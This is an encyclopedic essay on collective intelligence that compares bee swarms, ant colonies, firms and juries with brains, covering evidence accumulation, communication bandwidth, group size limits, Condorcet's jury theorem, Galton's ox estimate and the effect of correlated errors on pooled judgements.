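# Groups as decision-making systems: how far crowds, colonies and organisations work like brains

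## What it means to compare a group with a brain

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems or judge well together, whatever its members can do alone. Ant colonies, juries, firms and markets all have it to some degree. Since antiquity, writers have tried to explain how groups work by comparing them with a living body or a mind. In the twentieth century, psychologists and computer scientists also began to describe the brain as a kind of society whose members are too simple to understand what the whole is doing. Biologists, neuroscientists, economists, organisation theorists and philosophers now study parts of the subject.

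A monkey judging which way dots are moving and a honeybee swarm choosing a new home reach their decisions in a similar way. In a standard neuroscience experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of dots on a screen. Most of the dots jump about at random while some drift left or right, and the monkey reports the direction of the drift by moving its eyes. Some neurons become more active as evidence for leftward drift comes in, and others as evidence for rightward drift does. The monkey looks left or right when activity in the corresponding group gets high enough. When a honeybee swarm has left its old hive, several hundred scouts inspect cavities and advertise what they find, and the swarm moves when enough of them back the same site.

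A unit is one member of a decision-making system: a neuron, an insect, a person or a software agent. *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (Seeley et al., 2011) describes a decision process that brains and swarms share. In both, separate populations of units add up noisy evidence for different alternatives, each population suppresses its rivals, and the system chooses the alternative whose population passes a threshold.

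A group or a brain can reach a decision without any single unit having an overview. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study* points out that most bees in a swarm never visit any of the possible nest sites and most scouts visit only one, yet swarms consistently agree on the best. In *Hive minded*, Borofsky, Zhou and colleagues go further, writing that no individual bee or neuron is aware that a decision is taking place. Scientific American qualifies the same claim with "presumably", which seems wise because it is hard to test what a bee is aware of.

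### What a neuron does

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons, often thousands of them, at junctions called synapses. Some incoming signals raise the voltage across the cell's membrane (excitation) and others lower it (inhibition). Strong synapses move the voltage further than weak ones. Models represent this with a connection weight, a number for how strongly one unit's output affects another unit. If the voltage crosses a threshold the neuron fires: a brief electrical pulse runs down its output fibre to other neurons, which it excites or inhibits in turn. In the simplest model, a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ fires when

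w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

where θ is the threshold. Suppose a neuron has three inputs with weights 2, 2 and −3, and a threshold of 3. If the first two inputs are active, the sum is 4 and the neuron fires. Either of them alone gives 2, which is too little. If all three are active the sum is 1 and the neuron stays silent. So the cell responds to "A and B, without C", though it contains nothing but a sum and a cut-off. Real neurons also leak charge, so the timing of inputs matters, and the formula leaves that out.

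This already counts as information processing. As the term is used here, a system processes information when some of its states vary with facts about the world and it turns those states, by regular rules, into others that guide its behaviour. A thermostat does this, so the term doesn't imply understanding or experience.

Much of a group's information processing consists of discarding detail. Jessica Flack, who studies collective computation, gave an example at a Santa Fe Institute workshop, summarised by Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence*. Each monkey in a group has an imperfect knowledge of past fights and visibly signals submission to the animals it takes to be dominant. Together the signals form a network that compresses a long and messy history into a ranking of the whole group, which is more accurate than any one monkey's could be. The animals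 can then avoid fights they would lose, and a few clearly dominant ones can risk breaking up the fights of others.

### Groups as bodies and as brains

Plato matched the classes of an ideal city with reason, will and passion. Hobbes described the state as an artificial man with magistrates for joints. Spencer, in *The Social Organism* (1860), thought both had the biology wrong and had also treated society as something people assemble, like a watch, rather than something that grows. He listed four similarities between societies and organisms: both increase in mass, become more complex, develop parts that depend on each other, and outlive their members. He also listed four differences. A society has no fixed outer form, its living elements do not form a continuous mass, they can move about, and all of them can feel, whereas in an animal only a special tissue feels.

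Spencer then compared Parliament with the cerebrum. Both, he said, deal with representations of interests rather than the interests themselves, average competing claims, and leave the execution to older centres. He also compared telegraph wires to nerves, noting that the wires ran alongside railways as nerves run alongside arteries. Such likenesses are easy to find when nothing would count against them. But Spencer insisted that a society does not feel as a body does. It has no "corporate consciousness", he argued, so its welfare cannot take precedence over that of its citizens. His friend Thomas Henry Huxley used the same analogy to support the opposite politics. Elwick writes that Spencer saw a republican assembly where Huxley saw a body under the authority of its brain.

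In *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* (1911), the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued that an ant colony is literally an organism, which he defined as a coordinated system of activities for feeding, reproducing and protecting itself. In his account, the queen and the young males and females correspond to the germ cells, and the sterile workers to the rest of the body. A young queen who loses all her workers will raise another brood if she has enough fat, much as an animal regrows tissue.

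Wheeler compared the colony with an organism rather than a brain, but he raised a question that is also central to the brain comparison, which is what coordinates a colony that nobody rules. He dismissed the poet Maurice Maeterlinck's "spirit of the hive" and the biologist Hans Driesch's "entelechy", a non-physical organising agency, but had no mechanism to offer in their place. According to Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno (2019), in *Revising the Superorganism*, biologists largely abandoned the idea of the colony as an organism after the 1960s, when they came to prefer explanations based on genes and kinship. The idea returned in a narrower form, in which a colony counts as an organism if natural selection acts on it as a unit. Most researchers now explain the coordination by self-organisation, meaning local interactions without central control. Canciani and colleagues dispute this for honeybees,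 where they see a higher level of regulation.

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made the nervous system itself the model. Wiener brought the field to a general audience in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. The central idea of cybernetics was feedback, in which a system registers the effects of what it does and corrects itself. The political scientist Karl Deutsch applied this idea to states in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). In the preface (excerpted in Politika Perú's *The nerves of government*), he set aside the bones and muscles of the body politic to focus on its nerves, the channels through which it communicates and decides. He treated governing as a matter of steering more than of power. This approach raised questions that can be studied with data. Merritt, Russett and Dahl (2001), in *Karl Wolfgang Deutsch*, mention how decision-making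 systems cope with more messages than they can handle, and whether the ratio of a country's internal to its external communication shows how preoccupied it is with itself.

In *Brain of the Firm* (1972), the British management theorist Stafford Beer modelled the firm on the human nervous system. His model has five subsystems, ranging from the operating units, which correspond to muscles and organs, up to a policy-making centre, which corresponds to the cortex.

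Later management writers were often vaguer. In *On organizations as brains*, Andersen (1992) complained that Gareth Morgan, in his well-known use of the metaphor, described the brain from the outside and never asked how it works. Andersen's best example was a small Norwegian shipping company that lost half its employees, including many managers, in a plane crash. The remaining employees pooled what they knew, reorganised, and ran the firm very much as before. Andersen likened this to animals that keep functioning after large parts of their brains are removed. The parallel is suggestive, but it rests on a single anecdote, and people who work longer hours to cover for dead colleagues may have little in common with surviving neurons.

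### Brains as societies

In 1959 the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge reversed the comparison by describing pattern recognition as the work of a group. His scheme, Pandemonium, recognises patterns such as letters using simple programs called demons. Some demons each look for one feature, such as a horizontal bar. Other demons, one for each letter, "shout" more loudly the more of their features are present, and a last demon picks the loudest. This amounts to a weighted sum followed by a choice, which is close to the neuron formula above.

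In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter imagined an ant colony that holds conversations although none of its ants understands a word. In Andersen's paraphrase, anyone who looks in single ants for the knowledge of how to build an ant-hill is looking at the wrong level. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) explained the mind as made up of many small agents that are each mindless.

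Researchers still use the idea. At the workshop that Millhouse and colleagues reported, Jeff Hawkins argued that the cortex consists of many small columns of neurons, that each column builds its own model of the world from its own input, such as one fingertip, and that something like a vote resolves differences between the columns. Melanie Mitchell presented Copycat, a program that solves puzzles such as "if abc becomes aabbcc, what does def become?" Many small agents propose groupings and rules in parallel, and no single agent chooses the answer. Insect colonies partly inspired its design.

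Millhouse and colleagues add the condition that the parts of a collective must themselves have some agency, intelligence or ability to react to their surroundings, and that the intelligence of the whole must depend on that capacity. Without this condition, a computer chip with its billions of transistors would count as a collective. Bees clearly meet it. Whether neurons do depends on how demanding a definition of "agency" one uses.

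Colonies are also easier to observe than brains. Researchers can watch nearly every ant while a colony decides, which they cannot do with the neurons in a human brain. The biologist Iain Couzin told Live Science's *Head Butts & Waggle Dances* that with social insects "you can really see the individual components". For this reason, Sulis (2023), in *Collective Intelligence and Neurodynamics*, proposes colonies as stand-ins for nervous systems. The proposal assumes that the two represent, transfer and process information by similar methods, though Sulis notes that their dynamics are not identical.

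### Three claims that often run together

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from sliding between claims of very different strength.

The most modest claim is that **the same mathematics describes both groups and brains**. For some decisions the evidence is good. Seeley's team compared bee swarms with the Usher–McClelland model, a standard model of decision-making in primate brains, and found that both have populations that accumulate evidence, gradually lose some of it and inhibit one another. That model is itself a simplification of the brain. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* (2018) uses equations for the shares of bees that support each site to examine whether a colony as a whole responds to nest quality according to the laws psychologists have found in perception.

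Shared equations are also common in nature. A weight on a spring with some friction obeys

m·x″ + c·x′ + k·x = 0

and the charge in a simple electrical circuit obeys

L·q″ + R·q′ + q/C = 0

which is the same equation with other letters. Inductance L takes the place of mass and resistance R that of friction. An engineer can learn a great deal about one system from the other. Nobody concludes that the circuit has a spring in it.

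A stronger claim is that a group and a brain **perform the same functions**, such as choosing among options, remembering and correcting errors. To support this claim, researchers have to test what the group does under many conditions, and success at one function is weak evidence that it can perform the others. A swarm that chooses nests well, for example, may have nothing that corresponds to imagining the future.

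The boldest claim is that **a group literally has a mind**, meaning that it believes, wants or feels something. Deutsch (1966) came close to claiming this in *Political Self-awareness, Autonomy, and Sovereignty*. Deutsch distinguished messages about outside events from messages about other messages, and suggested that a system with the second kind "knows" that it knows, which is perhaps the simplest pattern of consciousness. By that standard, an office that audits its own reports would have the beginnings of consciousness, so the standard looks too low. Andersen thought talk of organisational consciousness went too far, because no organisation is nearly as complex as even an insect's brain.

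Inferring that a group has a mind because it functions like a brain requires a further premise. This is usually functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is what it does, whatever it is made of. Philosophers test this view with thought experiments such as a nation whose citizens imitate a brain. If functionalism is true, a group that did everything a mind does would have a mind, but the bee equations describe only how one choice unfolds over time, which is a tiny part of what a mind does. If functionalism is false, even a group that did everything a mind does might not have one. Either way, the success of the bee equations is not yet evidence that a swarm has a mind.

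### Levels of comparison

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing any system that processes information. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. An abacus and a pocket calculator both add, but with different steps and different parts. A group can likewise resemble a brain at one level and differ from it at another.

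Both a lone *Temnothorax* ant and a whole colony can choose a nest, so the two can be compared on the same problem despite their different implementations. In *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) asked whether they use the same algorithm. If the chooser compares options directly with each other, deciding between two should take longer than accepting one. If it evaluates them in parallel and acts as soon as any one is good enough, a second option should not cause this delay. The behaviour of lone ants fitted direct comparison, while that of colonies fitted parallel evaluation.

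The difference affects the quality of choices. In experiments that Sulis reviews, single ants split evenly between a dark nest with an average entrance and a bright nest with a narrow one. Ants like darkness and narrow entrances, so each nest had one advantage. When the researchers added a decoy, a dark nest with a wide entrance, single ants shifted towards the original dark nest. The decoy had given them no new reason to prefer it, and whole colonies did not make the same mistake.

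Marr preferred to begin with the problem. Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, begin at the other end, with the physical resources that a group has and an individual lacks. They sort these into sensing, states, processes and actions, and a flock of homing pigeons shows how each one scales:

- **Sensing.** The flock takes in whatever all its birds see, hear and smell. Two birds looking at the same church tower add less than two birds looking at different ones.
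- **States.** A single pigeon's state includes its position, its memories and its physical condition. The flock's state is the combination of all of these, together with facts that belong to no single bird, such as who is flying in front.
- **Processes.** Each bird still works things out in its own head. The flock also has the interactions between birds, as when one turns because its neighbour did.
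- **Actions.** If a pigeon can choose among eight headings, ten pigeons have 8¹⁰ joint choices, a little over a billion.

Sensing and processing thus add up across the birds, while the numbers of possible states and actions multiply. These are upper limits, and a flock can use only a fraction of them. One bird's memory of a landmark helps another only if the way the first bird flies conveys it. Signals take time and energy and carry little information. Most of the billion joint choices would scatter the flock. Birds that have learned different routes home also disagree about where to go. They tend to average their headings when the disagreement is small, and to follow a leader or split up when it is large. Cheating is difficult here, though, because a pigeon that flies with the flock contributes its own sense of direction whether it means to or not.

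A group sometimes gains an ability that its members lack altogether. Golden shiners, small fish that prefer the dark, swim faster where it is lighter. In simulations that reproduce their behaviour, each fish detects only the light level at its own position, so it cannot compare levels to find out which direction is darker. The shoal as a whole makes this comparison because the fish stay close together, so when those on the bright side speed up, the whole shoal turns towards the dark.

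More resources do not guarantee better decisions, however. Pilgrim and colleagues note that ant colonies choose better than lone ants when two nests are hard to tell apart, but that lone ants do better when the difference is easy to see, because a colony can amplify a few mistaken early assessments. They developed their framework for animals in groups and suggest that it also applies to neurons. The balance of constraints would be different for neurons, because those of one brain all travel in the same body, whereas a pigeon may have its own preferred route home.

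## How neurons, insects and people differ as parts of a network

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the number of synapses at roughly 10¹⁴, or more than a thousand for each neuron. Ant colonies range from a few hundred workers to about a million, and Sulis puts the number of cells in each worker's brain at around a million. The workers of the largest colonies would then have about 10¹² brain cells in total, over ten times the number of neurons in a human brain. No colony is ten times as clever as a person, so the number of cells matters less than how they connect.

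The brain is sparsely connected. Its neurons form about 7 × 10²¹ ordered pairs, and 10¹⁴ synapses can connect at most one pair in 70 million, whereas everyone in a committee of ten can talk to everyone else. The brain's advantage is that its connections are fast and a great many of them work at once. A fibre in the optic nerve can signal, to within a millisecond, when a visual feature appears, while a word in ordinary conversation takes about 300 milliseconds.

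### How much people can tell each other

Engineers measure communication in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated how many bits per second speech conveys, in a study that the French research agency CNRS summarised in *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019). Ten native speakers of each of 17 languages read 15 short texts aloud. The researchers multiplied the number of syllables per second by the information in each syllable, which is greater when the syllable is harder to predict from the one before. All 17 languages conveyed roughly 39 bits per second. A language with 5 bits per syllable needs almost eight syllables a second to reach that rate, while one with 8 bits per syllable needs about five.

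Listeners also use the rest of the conversation to predict what comes next. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how surprising each word was, given more than half a minute of preceding talk. "Protein" is a fairly rare word, for instance, but it is unsurprising in a sentence about the benefits of eating fish. Across almost 55,000 stretches of recorded English conversation, speech conveyed only about 13 bits of information per second. Listeners also help to regulate this rate. They tend to say "yeah" or "mhm" when the speaker has become predictable, and the speaker's next words usually carry more information.

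Zheng and Meister argue that people do almost everything at about 10 bits per second, counting only the differences that matter to the task. A fast typist produces ten characters a second, and each carries about one bit because English is predictable. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 226 bits, or 18 per second. Most of their other examples, from video games to solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, fall between 5 and 20 bits per second, although reading and recognising objects reach 30 to 50.

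According to Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that this limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Zheng and Meister do discuss unconscious processing, but mainly in learning to see. They calculate that kittens raised among vertical stripes need to absorb only about two bits to adapt to their surroundings, which doesn't answer the objection about movement. The result also depends on what counts as part of the task, since the force of a keystroke is noise for a typist but part of the performance for a pianist. Still, Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the case for conscious tasks was convincing, and most of what people tell each other in a group is deliberate.

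### Two hemispheres and two people

The corpus callosum, a thick bundle of nerve fibres, connects the two halves of the brain. *The Corpus Callosum and the Visual Cortex* cites a count from 1954 of 170 to 190 million fibres, and *An estimation of the absolute number of axons indicates that human cortical areas are sparsely connected* arrives at about 260 million by multiplying the bundle's cross-section by an assumed density. Suppose there are 200 million. By Zheng and Meister's estimate, each electrical pulse carries about two bits and a typical cortical neuron fires a few times a second, so one fibre carries around 10 bits per second. The whole bundle could then carry

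200,000,000 × 10 = 2 billion bits per second

which is about 50 million times the rate of speech. Two people would have to talk without a break for more than a year and a half to pass on what the bundle could carry in one second.

This is an upper estimate, because many fibres probably carry overlapping information. But even if 99.9 per cent of the information were redundant, the callosum would still carry about 50,000 times as much as speech. Each hemisphere receives half of the visual field, and this capacity lets the callosum help join the halves into a single view. Two people who each see half a picture can only describe their halves to each other, so neither sees the whole.

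Most links within the brain are far thinner. By the same count, the median number of axons (the output fibres of neurons) between two cortical areas is about 6,200. Hilgetag and Zikopoulos (2022), in *The highways and byways of the brain*, call the numbers linking most areas "astoundingly small". At 10 bits per fibre per second, such a link has roughly the capacity of an old dial-up modem, still over a thousand times that of speech. Fewer than 22 per cent of the cortex's main output cells send fibres beyond their own area. Brains and groups both do most of their work locally and pass on only a small part of it.

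Counting bits also understates what speech can do. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share. The short word "car" calls up a great deal that the listener already knows about cars, and one shout of "fire" can empty a building. But this works only as well as the codebooks match. In research that Xie and Alanwar cite, common nouns such as "penguin" had between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people, who assumed that everyone else shared theirs.

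A neuron adds up thousands of inputs at once, whereas a person at a noisy party can follow only one conversation. Faster technology may not help people take in much more. Zheng and Meister predict that a person with a brain implant would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, because the limit is how fast people think rather than how fast they type or speak. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) similarly argues that the rate at which people form and select meaningful distinctions may grow more slowly than the number of electrodes. If that is right, email and video calls can connect a person to more people without increasing how much they can take in.

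Members of a group therefore have to do most of the processing in their own heads and exchange conclusions, rather than tell everyone everything. This is a serious weakness when the parts of a problem all depend on one another from moment to moment.

It matters much less when a problem splits into large pieces with short answers, because a group can work on many pieces at once and a single mind cannot. Meister told Scientific American that it is a mystery why people can't have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. Even a chess grandmaster considers possible moves one at a time, whereas a team can divide them up and report back on which look promising.

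### Solid and liquid brains

Neurons mostly stay in place, while ants move around. Solé, Moses and Forrest (2019), in *Liquid brains, solid brains*, use this difference to divide information-processing systems into two kinds. Solid brains have units with fixed positions and lasting connections, while liquid brains have units that move around or lack lasting connections, as in ant colonies, termite colonies and the immune system.

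Solid and liquid brains can store information in different places. A solid brain can store it in connection weights, each of which can change separately. According to *Statistical physics of liquid brains* (Piñero and Solé, 2019), the stable states of liquid brains often depend on how many units of each type there are. In a bee swarm, for example, the number of scouts supporting each site matters, but not which scouts they are. A hundred interchangeable scouts choosing between two sites have only 101 possible states, since the number supporting the first site can range from 0 to 100. A hundred neurons that are each either on or off have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 10³⁰, if it matters which neuron is which. Counts are enough for choosing a nest or deciding how many workers should forage, but they are a poor way to store something as detailed as a face.

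Movement can also help a group reach agreement. Suppose that units are either black or white and must work out which colour is more common. Each one looks at itself and its nearest neighbours and adopts the majority colour. If the units stand still in a row, two black ones side by side will stay black however many white ones surround them, because each always sees two blacks and one white. *What is a liquid brain?* (2019) describes how this rule leaves stationary units stuck in patches of different colours. Units that move around meet others from different patches and can reach a common answer. They get there faster when they travel further and mix more.

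The division between solid and liquid networks is a matter of degree. Sulis points out that brains, too, have short-lived patterns of connection and parts that can stand in for one another. Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025), in *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*, treat solid and liquid as the ends of a spectrum and suggest that human groups can be liquid. Their example is hunter-gatherers, whose households move between camps of changing membership. But as they also note, people who part often meet again and stay friends in between, so human relationships can last even when each contact is brief.

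By these criteria a firm is fairly solid, because it has established posts and reporting lines, and most employees deal with the same colleagues for months or years. But managers can redraw those lines in a week, and nobody can rearrange the connections in a cortex that way. A crowd of strangers leaving a stadium is close to the liquid end. It can settle on an exit, but to carry out a detailed plan it would need to give particular people particular jobs, which would make it more solid. Online networks fall in between. The platform keeps a lasting record of who follows whom, but many exchanges are brief and users can add or drop a connection in a moment.

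### What the members know

A neuron is more complicated than the simplest model, which treats it as a weighted sum of its inputs. Harré and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate how one cortical neuron turns its inputs into outputs. But a neuron does not represent the decision it contributes to. An ant has more information, since it can inspect a nest, and it can even choose one alone. A person can hold a model of the whole situation, including what the other members believe and are trying to do.

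This makes groups of people better at dealing with the unexpected. A worker who notices that a production line is making the wrong part can stop it, explain the problem and suggest another way of working. The survivors at Andersen's shipping company could reorganise the firm because they understood what it was for. Harré and colleagues add that a leader can deliberately change the relationships within a group to change what the group does, which is something no neuron does.

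People's understanding of their group can also make it less reliable. Their models of it are incomplete and often contradict each other, and someone who thinks a procedure is mistaken may ignore it even when it would have worked. Members may also understand the group's aim but prefer their own. Simple units have an advantage wherever success depends on everyone following the same rule.

### Leaving and belonging elsewhere

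Brains have few spare parts. Zheng and Meister note that many types of neuron in the fruit fly exist in just two copies, one on each side of the brain, and that a small stroke in a person's visual cortex can destroy sight in one part of the visual field. A colony that loses a forager can send another, and a post in a firm usually outlasts the person who holds it. Turnover lets a group outlast its members and acquire skills ready-made. A company that needs a French speaker can hire one, but a brain can't import neurons already trained in French. But newcomers take time to learn the work, and people who leave take knowledge with them.

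A neuron belongs to one brain, and an ant normally belongs to one colony, whose workers can tell each other from outsiders. A person may belong to a family, a firm, a trade union and a choir. The firm loses some of that person's time and attention to the other groups, but it may also gain useful information from them. Belonging to several groups also makes the boundaries of each less clear. It is harder to say whether a contractor who works for three companies is part of any of them than whether a neuron is part of a brain.

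The anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed that people can maintain about 150 stable relationships. Primate species with a relatively large neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, tend to live in larger groups, and Dunbar extrapolated from this trend to estimate the expected size of a human group. Based on this number, the Swedish Tax Authority once reorganised its offices to keep each below 150 people. In *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) remark that this implicitly assumed its staff had no family or friends outside work.

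Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer data and methods that allow for how closely the species are related. One set of methods gave averages between 69 and 109, with 95 per cent intervals ranging from 4 to 520. Another gave averages between 16 and 42, with intervals ranging from 2 to 336. They concluded that nobody can derive a limit on human group size in this way.

Other evidence for a limit doesn't depend on primate brains. Supporters point to villages, military units and Christmas card lists of 100 to 200 people. Gonçalves, Perra and Vespignani (2011), in *Modeling Users' Activity on Twitter Networks*, studied 1.7 million Twitter users over six months and found that they could maintain at most 100 to 200 stable relationships. They looked for the point at which users with more friends start sending fewer replies to each one. *Testing Propositions Derived from Twitter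 Studies* found that point at about 87 friends in another sample. These studies make some limit on active relationships plausible, but they don't establish that it is 150, and people may run out of time before they reach any limit set by the brain.

A limit could also come from the cost of coordination. The number of possible pairs in a group of N people is N(N − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of N. *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* therefore describes a group's net output as

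Π = μN^β − λN²

where μ measures productivity, β how output grows with size, and λ the cost of coordination. If each extra person adds the same amount (β = 1), output is highest at N = μ/2λ. With μ = 30 and λ = 0.1, for example, the best size is 150, and halving the cost of coordination raises it to 300. On this account, the limit depends on how people organise their work as well as on their brains. A company can employ 100,000 people because most of them never need to talk to each other.

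## Combining many uncertain judgements

Adding members to a group makes it harder to coordinate, but can make its judgement more accurate. Pooling means combining the judgements or signals of many units into one, for example by voting or averaging. Pooling helps because units that judge separately tend to make different mistakes. If one person guesses too high and another too low, much of the error cancels in the average.

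### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed how majority voting can combine uncertain judgements. Suppose a group votes between two answers, one of which is correct. Suppose each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the votes are independent, so that learning whether one voter is right gives no clue about the others. Then a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (if both have an odd number of voters, which rules out ties), and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

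With three voters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three people vote independently and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 57.5 per cent of the time, hardly better than a single voter. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, and with 1,001 it is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This is because the share of correct votes tends to get closer to 55 per cent as the group grows, and the majority is right whenever that share is above 50 per cent. If each voter is slightly worse than a coin toss, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. When each has a 45 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right only 16 per cent of the time.

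The assumption of independence rarely holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops votes from influencing each other, but the same evidence, the same training or the same hot courtroom can still cause many voters to make the same mistake. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this problem arises in perhaps every court case. If the evidence is misleading in one trial in ten, a jury that interprets it perfectly will be wrong that often, however many jurors it has.

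It is hard to rescue the theorem by looking only at trials with the same kind of evidence. Among trials in which a witness tells a convincing lie, the jurors' remaining mistakes may well be independent, but each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. The more shared causes one holds fixed to make the votes independent, the harder it is to believe that voters are more likely to be right than wrong in every case.

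Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires easy cases to be at least as common as equally hard ones. For instance, cases in which each voter has a 55 per cent chance of being right must come up at least as often as cases in which each has a 45 per cent chance. All these theorems also assume that people vote for the answer they believe is right, which strategic voters may not do.

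### Galton's ox

At a livestock show in Plymouth in the early twentieth century, visitors paid sixpence to guess how much a fat ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards and analysed the 787 usable ones in *Vox Populi* (1907). He took the middle guess (the median) as the voice of the people, because a majority of entrants would have rejected any other figure as too high or too low. He reported a median of 1,207 lb and a true weight of 1,198 lb, a difference of less than 1 per cent.

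Both figures were slightly wrong. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) went back to Galton's papers and found that the median guess was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb. The mean guess, which Galton published only when a reader asked about it, was also 1,197 lb.

Later writers have sometimes exaggerated the crowd's success. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, write that the average was more accurate than the winner's guess, but the winner guessed 1,197 lb, the same as the average. Averaging was still better than picking one entrant to trust, because nobody could have known beforehand whom to pick, and about half of the entrants were wrong by 35 lb or more.

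The perfect result was partly luck. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, and if their errors were independent, the mean of 787 guesses would typically miss by 62/√787, or about 2 lb. The entrants were also well suited to the task, since they included butchers and farmers and were all competing for a prize. People who had never bought or sold cattle might all have made the same mistake, and then a larger crowd would not have helped much.

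### When errors are correlated

Correlated errors are errors that several units share, so pooling does not cancel them. To see how much they matter, suppose n judges estimate the same number, and each judge's error has variance σ² (the average squared error, if the judges are right on average). If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has variance σ²/n, so averaging 100 estimates reduces the typical error to a tenth of a single judge's.

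Now suppose that any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. One can think of each error as the sum of a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging divides the variance of the private parts by n but leaves the shared part as it was. The variance of the average is therefore

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

For ρ = 0.1 and n = 100, the bracket is 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109, so about 9 independent judges (1/0.109) would be as accurate as these 100. As n grows, the bracket approaches 0.1, so a group with this correlation, however large, is never more accurate than 10 independent judges. In general, the limit is 1/ρ independent judges.

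| Number of judges | Worth in independent judges if ρ = 0.01 | Worth in independent judges if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to notice, halves the value of 100 judges. Once a group is fairly large, it gains more from making its members' errors less alike than from adding members. If the correlation is 0.1, going from 100 judges to 200 raises their worth from 9.2 independent judges to 9.6, while halving the correlation raises it to about 17. A firm that wants a better sales forecast might therefore ask people who use different data and methods. It should also collect the forecasts before anyone discusses them, because people who hear each other's answers may copy each other's mistakes.

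### Noise that neurons share

Brains face the same limit. *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance* (Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome, 1994) starts from the puzzle that a single neuron can often detect a subtle change in a stimulus about as well as a trained observer can, even though the observer has a great many such neurons. If their noise were independent, pooling 100 of them would make the observer ten times as sensitive as any one cell.

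The researchers recorded simultaneously from pairs of neurons while repeatedly presenting the same stimulus. When one neuron fired more than usual, the other tended to do so too, with an average correlation of 0.12. By the formula above, even this weak correlation means that no pool of such neurons, however large, is worth more than about 8 (1/0.12) independent ones. Fifty neurons are worth 7.3 and a hundred are worth 7.8, so adding cells beyond 50 to 100 helps little.

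Shadlen and Newsome (1998), in *The Variable Discharge of Cortical Neurons*, arrived at a similar number using a model of how cortical neurons add up their inputs. They suggest that the cortex represents quantities by the firing rates of groups of 50 to 100 neurons. Neurons in such a group share many inputs, which is one reason their noise is correlated. Mazurek and Shadlen (2002) simulated a pool of neurons with an average correlation of 0.2 and found that its overall activity kept fluctuating even though the signal it carried was constant. By the formula, 100 neurons with that correlation are worth 4.8 independent ones, and 500 are worth 5.

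Correlated noise explains only part of the puzzle. Sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of independent neurons, so a pool equivalent to eight independent neurons should still be nearly three times as sensitive as one. Perhaps the pool includes less sensitive neurons, or later stages of processing add noise.

Pooling also makes the brain faster. A single neuron fires so irregularly that the brain would have to wait for many pulses to estimate its rate. Shadlen and Newsome calculate that 100 neurons together give a reliable estimate within 10 to 50 milliseconds, about the time between two pulses of one cell. Groups of people seldom gain time this way, because collecting 100 opinions usually takes longer than asking one person.

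The formula applies to averages, but shared noise does less damage when the task is to compare. If two pools of neurons favour opposite directions of movement and the same noise raises the activity of both, subtracting one pool's activity from the other's removes the noise. Similarly, judges who all mark too generously will score every skater too high but can still rank them correctly.

### What diversity guarantees

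The social scientist Scott Page gave the name "diversity prediction theorem" to a simple relation between a crowd's error and the errors of its members:

crowd's squared error = average squared error of the members − diversity

The crowd's estimate is the mean of the individual estimates, and diversity is the average squared distance of those estimates from that mean. Suppose three people estimate a quantity as 80, 100 and 150 when the truth is 100. Their mean is 110, so the crowd's squared error is 10² = 100. The individual squared errors are 400, 0 and 2,500, which average about 967. The estimates lie 30, 10 and 40 from the mean, so diversity is (900 + 100 + 1,600)/3, or about 867. Subtracting diversity from the average individual squared error gives 967 − 867 = 100, which is the crowd's squared error.

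The relation is an identity, so it holds for any set of numbers, including random ones. Since diversity is never negative, the crowd's squared error can't exceed the average squared error of its members. But it can easily exceed that of the best member, who in this example was exactly right.

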